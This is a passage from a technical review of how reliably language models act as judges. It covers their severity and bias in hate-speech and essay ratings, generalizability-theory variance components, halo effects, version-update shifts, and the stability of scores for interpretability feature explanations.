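| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 |

All nine models are below the median human rater, so they call comments hateful more readily than the typical person did. The models also differ a good deal from one another. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B are 1.09 logits apart, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings are about three times GPT-5.4's.

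The capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, had a correlation of 0.52 with severity across 33 models that rated the reference comments, so more capable models tended to be more reluctant to flag a comment. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the cause may be changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgement of nuance. The correlation leaves almost three quarters of the variation in severity unexplained, and models from the same developer sometimes differed widely. It is also weaker evidence than 33 independent models would provide, since many of the models are versions from the same few developers.

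### Rating categories out of order

A question with five options has four thresholds, and each should be higher than the one before. If they are out of order, at least one option is never the most likely answer. For example, if a question has three options and thresholds at 1 and −1, the middle option is more likely than the lowest only when θ − δ − α is above 1, and more likely than the highest only when θ − δ − α is below −1, so the middle option is never the most likely.

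The models' thresholds were in order for four of the questions, including sentiment and respect. Insult and status each had one step out of order, and dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no overall order. Yet the models agreed well with one another on most of these questions. On violence, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.758 for the models and 0.697 for people. The models agreed with one another more than people did on all ten questions except genocide.

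Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone can't establish that a rating scale works. This seems right, although their agreement figures come from the 70 reference comments and their thresholds from the larger set. Disordered thresholds mean that the options fail to mark distinct levels, although, as the Council of Europe chapter notes, they don't break the mathematics of the model. Human ratings can have this problem too. The corpus's creators had already merged the five genocide options into two because people's thresholds were poorly calibrated. The five-point scales that rubric judges use for features could have the same fault, and a high correlation between two judges wouldn't reveal it.

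### Severity that depends on what is being rated

One severity per judge is enough only if the judge is equally strict throughout. Differential rater functioning is the name for severity that changes with the kind of object or the conditions of rating. To test for it, the researcher adds a term for each combination of judge j and group m:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − βⱼₘ

If βⱼₘ is zero, judge j is as severe on group m as it is overall. A same-family effect would be a term of this kind, with the explainer's developer as the group.

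Sachdeva and Boudol first let severity vary by question. The interaction between model and question differed significantly from zero in 30 of the 90 combinations. All nine models were more ready than expected to answer yes to the overall hate speech question, but generally less ready to see dehumanisation, violence or genocide. About 65% of people said that a comment using profanity while telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. People and models agreed that a comment describing violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models read the severe questions more literally and apply the overall label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group, perhaps because of safety training.

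A single severity estimate averages over these opposite tendencies. Something similar may explain why neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Llama 70B consistently scored feature explanations more severely than the other.

Most models also became more severe when the genocide question came near the start and the sentiment question near the end. The change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). For GPT-OSS, the odds of moving up a category fell by a factor of 1.84, or 0.61 logits, which is more than half the distance between the most and least severe models in the table. The order may not account for all of this, since the reordered prompt also left out an example that had helped to define dehumanisation. Either way, severity depends on the prompt as well as the model. When the researchers asked each question in a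 separate prompt, MiniMax's severity went from −0.40 to −1.03, while most of the others moved by less than 0.2.

Finally, severity varied with the group a comment was about. The difference was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, far more than chance would produce. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most did the same with comments about Jewish people. The models were generally more lenient with comments about gay people. With comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally more lenient and the less capable ones more severe.

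These differences are relative to the human scale, so they don't show whether the models or the human raters are biased. If the human raters had been too reluctant to flag comments about Muslims, an even-handed model would show the same pattern. This is less of a problem for feature explanations, because researchers can compare a scorer's answers with recorded activations.

### A reliable panel that measures something else

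*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can remain after an analysis adjusts for severity. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues then fitted the Rasch model separately to the human ratings and the language models' ratings.

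The reported separation reliability, which is the share of variance in the summaries' estimated quality that isn't measurement error, was 0.948 for the panel of models and 0.859 for the panel of people. Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the panels. A reliability of 0.859 means true variance is 6.1 times error variance. With 17 such people instead of eight, the ratio would be 12.9 and the reliability about 0.93.

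Despite these high reliabilities, the two panels' quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Measurement error can't explain this, because if both panels had measured the same quality with these reliabilities, the correlation would have been about √(0.948 × 0.859), or 0.90. The models distinguished between the summaries very consistently, but largely on a different basis than the people did.

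The reliability estimate is also likely to be too high, because the calculation treats the models' errors as independent although 16 of the 17 models come from five families. If related models misjudge a summary in the same way, the analysis attributes their shared error to the summary's quality. A halo effect across the four dimensions would also inflate the estimate.

Some of the disagreement came from the human raters. With only the seven largest models, the rank correlation between the panels rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41. When Cong and colleagues also left out the crowd workers, it rose to 0.69. The language models were therefore much closer to the experts than the original correlation of 0.37 suggests. Even the largest models were small by current standards.

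Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions. They averaged the absolute difference for each summary and dimension, and called the result residual hardness. The correlation between people and language models on this measure was only 0.145. They classed ratings as hard to predict if their residual hardness was above the panel's median. By that standard, consistency ratings were hard to predict in 75% of cases for the language models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Rating consistency requires checking claims against the source article, which small models may struggle to do.

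Giving every judge a separate severity on each dimension hardly helped, and the rank correlation was still only 0.12. So the judges' differences depended on the individual summary, not only on how strict each judge was about a dimension such as fluency. But residual hardness mixes several things, including disagreement among judges and faults in the Rasch model, and Cong and colleagues warn against treating it as a pure measure of difficulty.

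### Equal discrimination or a freer model

The assumption of equal discrimination is the most disputed part of the Rasch approach. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, reject it. They use the graded response model, in which the probability of a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The bₖ are thresholds, and a is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises with quality. Choi and colleagues gave seven language models an original prompt and three altered versions, containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version had its own a and thresholds. They considered a Rasch-type model too restrictive because it requires the same discrimination for every version, while a judge may be more sensitive to quality under some wordings than others.

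The same objection applies to differences between judges. Suppose that one judge has a discrimination of 1 and another 0.5, with all thresholds at zero. The first accepts an object at 2 logits with probability 0.88 and an object at −2 with probability 0.12, while the second accepts them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The second judge therefore looks one logit too severe on the good object and one logit too lenient on the bad one, so its additive severity depends on which objects are in the test. This casts some doubt on the link between capability and severity in the hate speech study. If less capable models discriminate less, they will answer yes too often to questions where yes is rarely the right answer, such as the one on genocide, and so will appear less severe.

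Defenders of the Rasch model accept that judges can differ in discrimination, but they regard this as a fault in the measurement. When discrimination differs, the object's measure no longer cancels in a comparison of two judges, so judge B may be stricter than judge A on some objects but not on others. The model's defenders think the data should fit the model, so researchers should investigate a judge that doesn't fit rather than add a parameter to accommodate it, which would only hide the problem.

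A freer model can also give too little weight to an unbiased judge. It estimates a judge's discrimination from how closely that judge's ratings follow the quality estimates, which come from the panel's own ratings. If most of the panel share a bias, the one judge without it will appear to discriminate poorly, and its ratings will count for less. The Rasch model at least gives every judge's ratings the same weight.

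Neither model can show that a panel is measuring the right thing. In Choi and colleagues' study, judges of AI-generated images reached reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their ratings had close to zero correlation with people's ratings.

How much the choice matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Linacre and colleagues fitted their examination data twice, once with the same thresholds for all 15 judges and once with separate thresholds for each. Threshold spacing indirectly measures discrimination, so this comparison partly tests the same question. The two analyses ranked the candidates almost identically (correlation 0.998), but the range of the judges' severities doubled, from 0.86 to 1.72 logits. A researcher who only wants to rank explanations might therefore need only the simpler model. One who wants to measure the judges should fit both and be wary of any severity that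 changes between them, especially when the judges differ in skill as much as Llama 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

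## Generalizability theory, applied to twelve language models grading essays

The Rasch model estimates how strict each judge is. Anyone who relies on the scores also needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in strictness. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates this by dividing the variance of the scores among its sources.

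*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied generalizability theory to twelve language models grading student essays. The main set is 977 practice essays on eight topics for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The ENEM rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, so totals run from 0 to 1,000. Every model graded every essay at least three times. A second set has 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP corpus, each already graded by two trained people. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

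Sunkavalli, who worked alone, set the hypotheses and analyses before the main data collection and reported the ones that failed. No outsider can confirm the date of this plan because Sunkavalli kept it in personal files. Sunkavalli also ran several further tests after seeing the first results, including those on anchor essays and the second halo comparison described below.

### Objects, facets and designs

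The object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart, which here is the essay. A facet is any other source of variation, such as the judge, the essay topic or the repetition. An essay's universe score is the average it would receive across all the judges and repetitions that the researcher would accept as interchangeable. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the theory, compares the universe score to the "true score" of older test theory, except that the universe score depends on which conditions the researcher wants to generalise to. The universe score is a consensus and may be wrong, for example too low if every acceptable judge is too harsh.

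A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set, and fixed if the researcher cares only about the conditions in the study. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) treated raters as random, because other raters would have served equally well, and the two types of creativity task as fixed, because they had written the rating scales only for those two. A laboratory that will always use the same language model as its judge can treat the judge as fixed, but anyone who may switch models or compare results across laboratories should treat it as random. Instructions can also be a facet. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompt as a sample from the wider range that researchers use.

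When a study includes only one condition of a facet, the facet is hidden, which means it still affects the scores but nobody can estimate by how much. The scorer is a hidden facet in any interpretability paper that uses a single model to score its explanations.

In a crossed design, every judge grades every object. In a nested design, each condition of one facet occurs with only one condition of another. For example, in *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, different tutors rated the students on each occasion, so the analysis couldn't estimate whether particular tutors favoured particular students. Sunkavalli's judges are crossed with the essays, while the essays are nested within topics because each essay addresses only one topic.

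### Calculating variance components

The simplest crossed design has essays, judges and one score for each combination. The theory treats a score as the sum of an overall mean, an essay effect, a judge effect and a remainder. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(score) = σ²(essay) + σ²(judge) + σ²(remainder)

Suppose two judges grade three essays:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Mean |
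|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 700 | 600 | 650 |
| Essay 2 | 600 | 560 | 580 |
| Essay 3 | 500 | 400 | 450 |
| Mean | 600 | 520 | 560 |

The remainder for each score is the score minus the essay's mean and the judge's mean, plus the overall mean. The remainders are 10, −20 and 10 for judge A, and −10, 20 and −10 for judge B. Their squares add up to 1,200. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom, (3 − 1) × (2 − 1), gives a remainder variance of 600.

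The variance of the essay means is 10,300, but this is too high as an estimate of how much the essays differ, because the remainder also spreads the means out. Each mean averages two scores, so the correction is 600 / 2:

σ²(essay) = 10,300 − 300 = 10,000

The variance of the judge means is 3,200, and each averages three scores:

σ²(judge) = 3,200 − 200 = 3,000

When each judge scores each essay only once, the remainder mixes judges' consistent differences over particular essays with chance variation. Judge B may consistently score essay 1 lower than judge A does, or its one score may have come out low by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that only repeated scores from the same judge for the same essay can separate the two. Sunkavalli therefore had each judge grade each essay several times.

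### Where the variation in essay scores came from

These are the components for the ENEM total score:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (within a topic) | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Topic (prompt) | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |

The essay component is the signal, since it reflects differences between essays on which the judges agree. It is a little over half of the total. Sunkavalli chose the essays to cover the range of human scores evenly, and the share would differ with another mix of essays.

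The judge component is the variance in severity. Its square root, 64 points, is the typical distance between one judge's average and the panel's. When one judge grades every essay, severity doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect which essays pass a fixed mark. When different judges grade different essays, it affects the ranking too.

The judge-by-essay component is the disagreement between judges about particular essays that remains after accounting for each judge's overall severity. It adds error to rankings as well as absolute scores. Having the same judge grade an essay more times doesn't reduce it, because the judge's score for that essay is off in the same direction each time.

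Repetition variance is the variation in a judge's scores when it grades the same essay more than once. Much of it came from Sunkavalli's choice of a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output more random than a temperature of zero does. At zero, between 38% and 100% of the repetition variance disappeared, depending on the judge.

Some topics received higher scores than others. Because each essay covers one topic, the topic component can't show whether those topics were easier or attracted better writers. The small judge-by-topic component means each judge was about equally strict on all eight topics. If the texts were grouped by the explainer's developer instead of by topic, a same-family effect would appear in the judge-by-developer component.

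### Relative and absolute coefficients

A reliability coefficient is the share of variance in the final scores that comes from the objects. There are two versions because the judge component counts as an error for some uses and not for others. Let E, J, T and R stand for essay, judge, topic and repetition, and suppose that n judges each grade every essay k times. For essays on the same topic, the two coefficients are

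relative = σ²(E) / [σ²(E) + σ²(JE)/n + σ²(R)/(nk)]

absolute = σ²(E) / [σ²(E) + (σ²(J) + σ²(JT) + σ²(JE))/n + σ²(R)/(nk)]

The relative version, which researchers call the generalizability coefficient, applies when only the order of the essays matters and the same judges grade all of them. The absolute version, the dependability coefficient, applies when the level matters as well. Inserting Sunkavalli's components gives these values:

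| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reading | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, three readings | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| One judge, unlimited readings | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Three judges, one reading each | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Three readings by one judge cost about as much as one reading by each of three similarly priced judges, but they reduce the error in the scores much less. A single reading by a judge picked at random from the panel has an absolute error variance of 9,641, so its standard error is 98 points out of 1,000.

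Sunkavalli reports much higher figures. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one reading, and the other three reached it with two. Those figures include only a judge's own repetition noise as error. With average noise, the result is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, compared with 0.59 when severity and judge-by-essay disagreement also count as error. The higher figure describes how well a judge would reproduce its own scores, but does not show whether another judge would give similar ones.

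The gain from adding judges is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the analysis counts shared errors as signal, as it did for the panel that rated news summaries, and six of the twelve judges here are Anthropic models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that even very different judges make many of the same mistakes. They compared three language models with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. On language learners' essays, the average agreement between judges was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human labels was only 0.18. Noise in the human labels could explain part of this gap.

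Severity is not always the larger problem. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), seven AI raters and two trained people graded 120 Chinese texts by 30 students. The AI raters differed less in average severity than the two people did, but they disagreed more about which students had done better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI raters. Two people are too few for a good estimate of how much human severity varies. The researchers also gave the models sample answers at several score levels, which may have brought their severities closer together.

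In the same study, treating the task facet as fixed rather than random raised the coefficient for one AI rater and one email task from 0.29 to 0.65. The coefficient rises because a student's luck with that particular task then counts as signal instead of error. A benchmark that scores explanations on one fixed set of snippets would get a higher coefficient for the same reason.

### Severity that correlations miss

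On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. These were the most lenient and most severe of the twelve models, 219 points apart, but their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, so a researcher who chose a judge by correlation would not see a difference this large.

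Eleven of the twelve judges were stricter than the human graders, and the panel's average was 88 points lower. The variance components don't include this difference, because they describe only how judges differ from one another.

On each of the four sets of ASAP essays, the strictest and most lenient of eleven models were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, while the two trained human raters differed by at most 1.0%. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviations of severity, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the trained raters. Untrained raters can also differ widely in severity. It accounted for 27% of the score variance on one type of creativity task and 57% on the other among the online raters whom Hass and colleagues recruited, compared with 16.7% for the ENEM judges. The tasks are too different for an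 exact comparison, but models with only a rubric to guide them seem closer to untrained people than to trained examiners.

Severity also depended on the essays and the instructions. Qwen3 32B's scores were below the human raters' by 1.1% of the score range on one ASAP set and by 31.6% on another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but with reworded English instructions the correlation was only 0.56. Asking for one overall score on the ENEM essays instead of five shifted some judges' severity by more than three quarters of a standard deviation. A severity estimate therefore applies only to one model with one set of instructions on one kind of material. The judges also had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing before giving a score.

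A single severity value may not be enough even within one test. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a selection effect, because some essays reach the top fifth only when a human grader is generous, and almost any second grader would score those essays lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by the first human rater's score and compared the models' scores with the second rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, stretched it on one, and did neither on the other. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores would only partly correct them on three of those sets.

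### Version updates

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, so Sunkavalli could measure how an update changes severity on identical essays. A positive change means the newer model is more lenient. The last column gives the 90% interval for the change in agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratically weighted kappa. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most.

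| Update | Change in average score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would produce. They also had no consistent direction. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to get 0.74 standard deviations worse even if their writing had not changed.

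Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would shift severity but leave agreement the same, so that the usual checks would miss the change. Agreement is still a poor check for shifts in severity, because a change in it doesn't show their size or direction. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions worked better, detecting four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, between the two Opus models, took about 100 essays.

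Every model ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a change could have come from either the platform's software or the model. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. By then, the model had graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

### Repetition and anchor essays

Averaging several readings makes a judge's score more stable, but it doesn't move the score towards the right value. The average squared error is the sum of two parts:

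mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For Sonnet 4.6, the typical error (the square root of the left side) was 243 points after averaging three readings, and the average error was −189. The average error accounts for 189² / 243², or 60%, of the total. If this judge's repetition noise is typical of the panel, one reading would have given a typical error of about 246, so the two extra readings reduced the typical error by about three points.

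On the ASAP essays, Sunkavalli compared the models' errors with the disagreement between the two trained raters. The best model had a smaller error than the second rater on one of the four sets (2.63 against 2.74 points) and a larger one on the other three. These results contradicted the preregistered claim that models with repeated readings would be as accurate as a second trained rater.

Anchors, which are essays with known human scores, helped more. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from all its other scores. Across the panel, this reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first 10. Fitting a straight line between the judge's scores and the human scores reduced the error to 154, though with so few anchors the difference could be due to chance. A more flexible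 method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the anchor essays.

The remaining error is large enough to change pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. After correction with 100 anchors, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing on the human scores.

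Sunkavalli describes what remains after correction as judge-specific disagreement, but the variance components suggest that the judges share most of it. A typical error of 160 points corresponds to a variance of 25,600, and the judge-specific components and leftover repetition noise add up to only about 4,300. The rest, more than four fifths, is the difference between the score the judges tend to agree on and the human score. The judges may share a mistake, or the human scores may be wrong. The data can't separate these explanations because the human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and publish one set of scores without identifying the grader. The trained ASAP raters correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77, which suggests that errors in the ENEM human scores account for a large part of the difference. Either way, adding more models to the panel wouldn't remove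 the shared part.

### Measuring halo

Scores on the five ENEM criteria should correlate even without halo, because students who argue well usually also write well. To isolate the halo, Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model and took the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay higher than the Rasch model predicts on both grammar and argument, a general impression may have raised both scores. The halo measure is the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of criteria.

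This measure averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. It can't distinguish a general impression from an honest difference of opinion, because a judge whose honest ratings of an essay are higher than the panel's on every criterion produces the same pattern.

The planned comparison suggested that models have more halo than people. The human baseline was 0.148, from trained raters on two of the ASAP sets. The models exceeded it by slightly more than the 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set as the threshold. But the models had rated Portuguese essays on five criteria, and the people had rated English essays on different ones. Sunkavalli therefore had the models rate the same English essays on the same criteria as the people and analysed all the ratings together. The result reversed:

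| Essay set | Median model | Range of models | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' values had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis, and their ratings hadn't changed since. The values probably changed because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from the ratings of everyone in the analysis. When the analysis included only the two people, an impression they shared counted as the essay's quality and did not appear in the residuals. In the joint analysis, eleven models outnumbered them, so the models' shared impressions counted as quality instead, and the people's appeared as halo. If so, the second comparison favours the models just as the first favoured the people. Sunkavalli considers the question open and points out that the second test might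 not have been run if the first had had the opposite result.

When six of the cheaper models graded 125 essays with a separate call for each criterion, without seeing their other scores, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Part of the remaining correlation may come from models forming the same general impression of the essay each time. Rao and Callison-Burch, who also had their judges take one criterion at a time, report that the cost rises far less than the number of requests. Applying this method to feature explanations would mean splitting prompts such as the one in *SAEVerbalizer* into one call per judgement.

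### Judge leaderboards

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judge agrees best with people. He estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by agreement before and after. Of the 66 pairs of judges, 16 swapped places. The largest swap involved a difference in kappa of 0.029, whereas shuffling the corrections at random among the judges could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The study therefore found no evidence that severity distorts the ranking of judges.

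This null result is weak because the test could detect only swaps larger than about 0.11. Across all the essays, the best and worst judges were just 0.20 apart. The five best judges before correction were within 0.031 of one another, so their order was mostly noise.

### Coefficients that describe the objects more than the judge

The numerator of a reliability coefficient is the variance among the objects being measured, so the coefficient depends on which objects the researcher chose. If the ENEM essays had differed half as much in quality and the judges had made the same errors, the relative coefficient for one reading would have been 0.39 instead of 0.72.

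Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how far this can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had assembled the answers from known elements, so the correct verdicts were certain. The statistic in question was KR-20, an older reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · [1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²]

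In KR-20, K is the number of elements, p is the share of answers credited with each element, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have meant rating a perfect judge just as poorly. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

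The coefficient can't separate the judge's errors from differences between answers and between elements, because a single judge under a single prompt has no variance component of its own. Zhu extends the criticism to Choi and colleagues, who varied the prompt but still took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. A fixed threshold penalises a judge for grading objects that happen to be similar. Comparing judges on the same objects avoids this problem, but the most reliable judge may not be the most accurate, since repeated errors can raise the coefficient.

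A version of the absolute coefficient for pass marks invites another misreading. With μ for the average score, λ for the pass mark and σ²(error) for the absolute error variance, it is

Φ(λ) = [σ²(object) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(object) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(error)]

Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of six elements, the judge made the right decision on 90.0% of the answers, while Φ(λ) was 0.52. For the correct verdicts, Φ(λ) was only 0.54.

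Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge accepts an absent element and how often it rejects a present one. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones, a leniency that the coefficients had not shown. The same check is harder for scorers of feature explanations, because the recorded activations show whether the feature was active on a snippet but not whether the snippet fits the explanation. When a scorer accepts a snippet on which the feature was inactive, it may have been too lenient, or it may have correctly applied an explanation that was too broad.

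## How far a feature's score depends on the pipeline

Sunkavalli could measure how judges differed in severity because twelve of them graded the same essays. The nearest equivalent for explanations of features is a study by van der Ben and colleagues, who varied the text, the examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and measured how much each change moved the scores. They used the same scorer throughout, so their results show how unstable the scores are but not how much of that instability comes from judges.

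### Five experiments

The features came from SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In the standard set-up, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation from the ten snippets that activated a feature most strongly. These came from 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens in the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Gemini Flash then scored the explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment changed one part of this for up to 267 features:

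- Corpus: the Pile, general web text (C4), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub, with a new explanation for each.
- Sample: five random draws of ten snippets from the feature's 100 strongest, again with a new explanation for each.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
- Paraphrase: the original explanation or one of three rewordings by Gemini Flash, all scored on the same snippets.
- Architecture: three designs of SAE, known as BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard.

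### Intraclass correlation and top-k overlap

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features. Let F be the variance between features. Let C be the variance of shifts that move every feature's score alike, as when one corpus gives higher scores than another. V is everything else, including noise and changes peculiar to single features. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe two versions that allow for such shifts:

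absolute agreement = F / (F + C + V)

consistency = F / (F + V)

These match the absolute and relative coefficients of generalizability theory for a single condition. An older one-way version assumes that C is zero. Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version for samples and the absolute-agreement version for corpora, explainers and paraphrases. They call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor.

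Top-k overlap measures whether the same features come out on top. If A and B are the k best features under two conditions, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two random lists of k features, drawn from N, would have an overlap J of about k / (2N − k). Dividing the observed J by this value gives the lift, so a lift of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce. With 239 features and lists of ten, identical lists have a lift of 46.8, and lists that share one feature have a lift of 2.5. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, had proposed a similar chance-corrected index for algorithms that choose input variables.

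### Reliability under each change

These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Sample | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
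| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference to simulation or detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made them easier for it to recognise. The result mostly held when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the Pythia explanations instead, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection. For purity, the ICC fell to 0.459.

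Changing the explainer matters more, though detection scores remain reliable. Every metric has poor reliability when the corpus or the sample changes, and simulation scores from different samples have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about zero.

Fuzzing is unreliable under every change, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But their fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, compared with medians around 0.76 for Paulo and colleagues. Guessing gives 0.50, and scores close to chance vary little between features, which lowers the ICC. The unreliability may therefore come from this version of fuzzing, or from Gemini Flash's limited ability to do it.

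Average scores can be stable while the scores of individual features change a lot. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, although the ICC was 0.151. Across explainers, the ICC was 0.747, just short of good, but the lift for the ten best features was 2.56, which works out to one feature in common. Ties probably explain some of this. Detection uses ten activating and ten non-activating snippets with yes-or-no answers, so scores move in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore share a score, and the choice of a top ten among them is partly arbitrary.

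### Shifts shared by all features

A negative ICC, according to van der Ben and colleagues, means that the rankings are less consistent than chance. This is a misreading. A share of variance can't be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues show what goes wrong when the one-way formula meets data with shared shifts. With k conditions, it then estimates

(F − C/k) / (F + C + V − C/k)

This is negative whenever C is more than k times F, even if the features keep exactly the same order.

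The samples did have large shared shifts. On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five samples were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. The published averages, standard deviations and ICCs are enough for a rough division of the variance across samples:

| Metric (Pythia) | Features (F) | Shared shift (C) | Everything else (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7% | 44% | 49% |
| Detection | 18% | 1% | 81% |
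| Fuzzing | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Purity | 7% | 40% | 53% |

Only the last column affects how features rank. Without the shared shift, the consistency of simulation scores is still poor, at about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. To rank the Pythia features with a reliability of 0.75, a researcher would have to average about 22 samples for simulation or 14 for detection.

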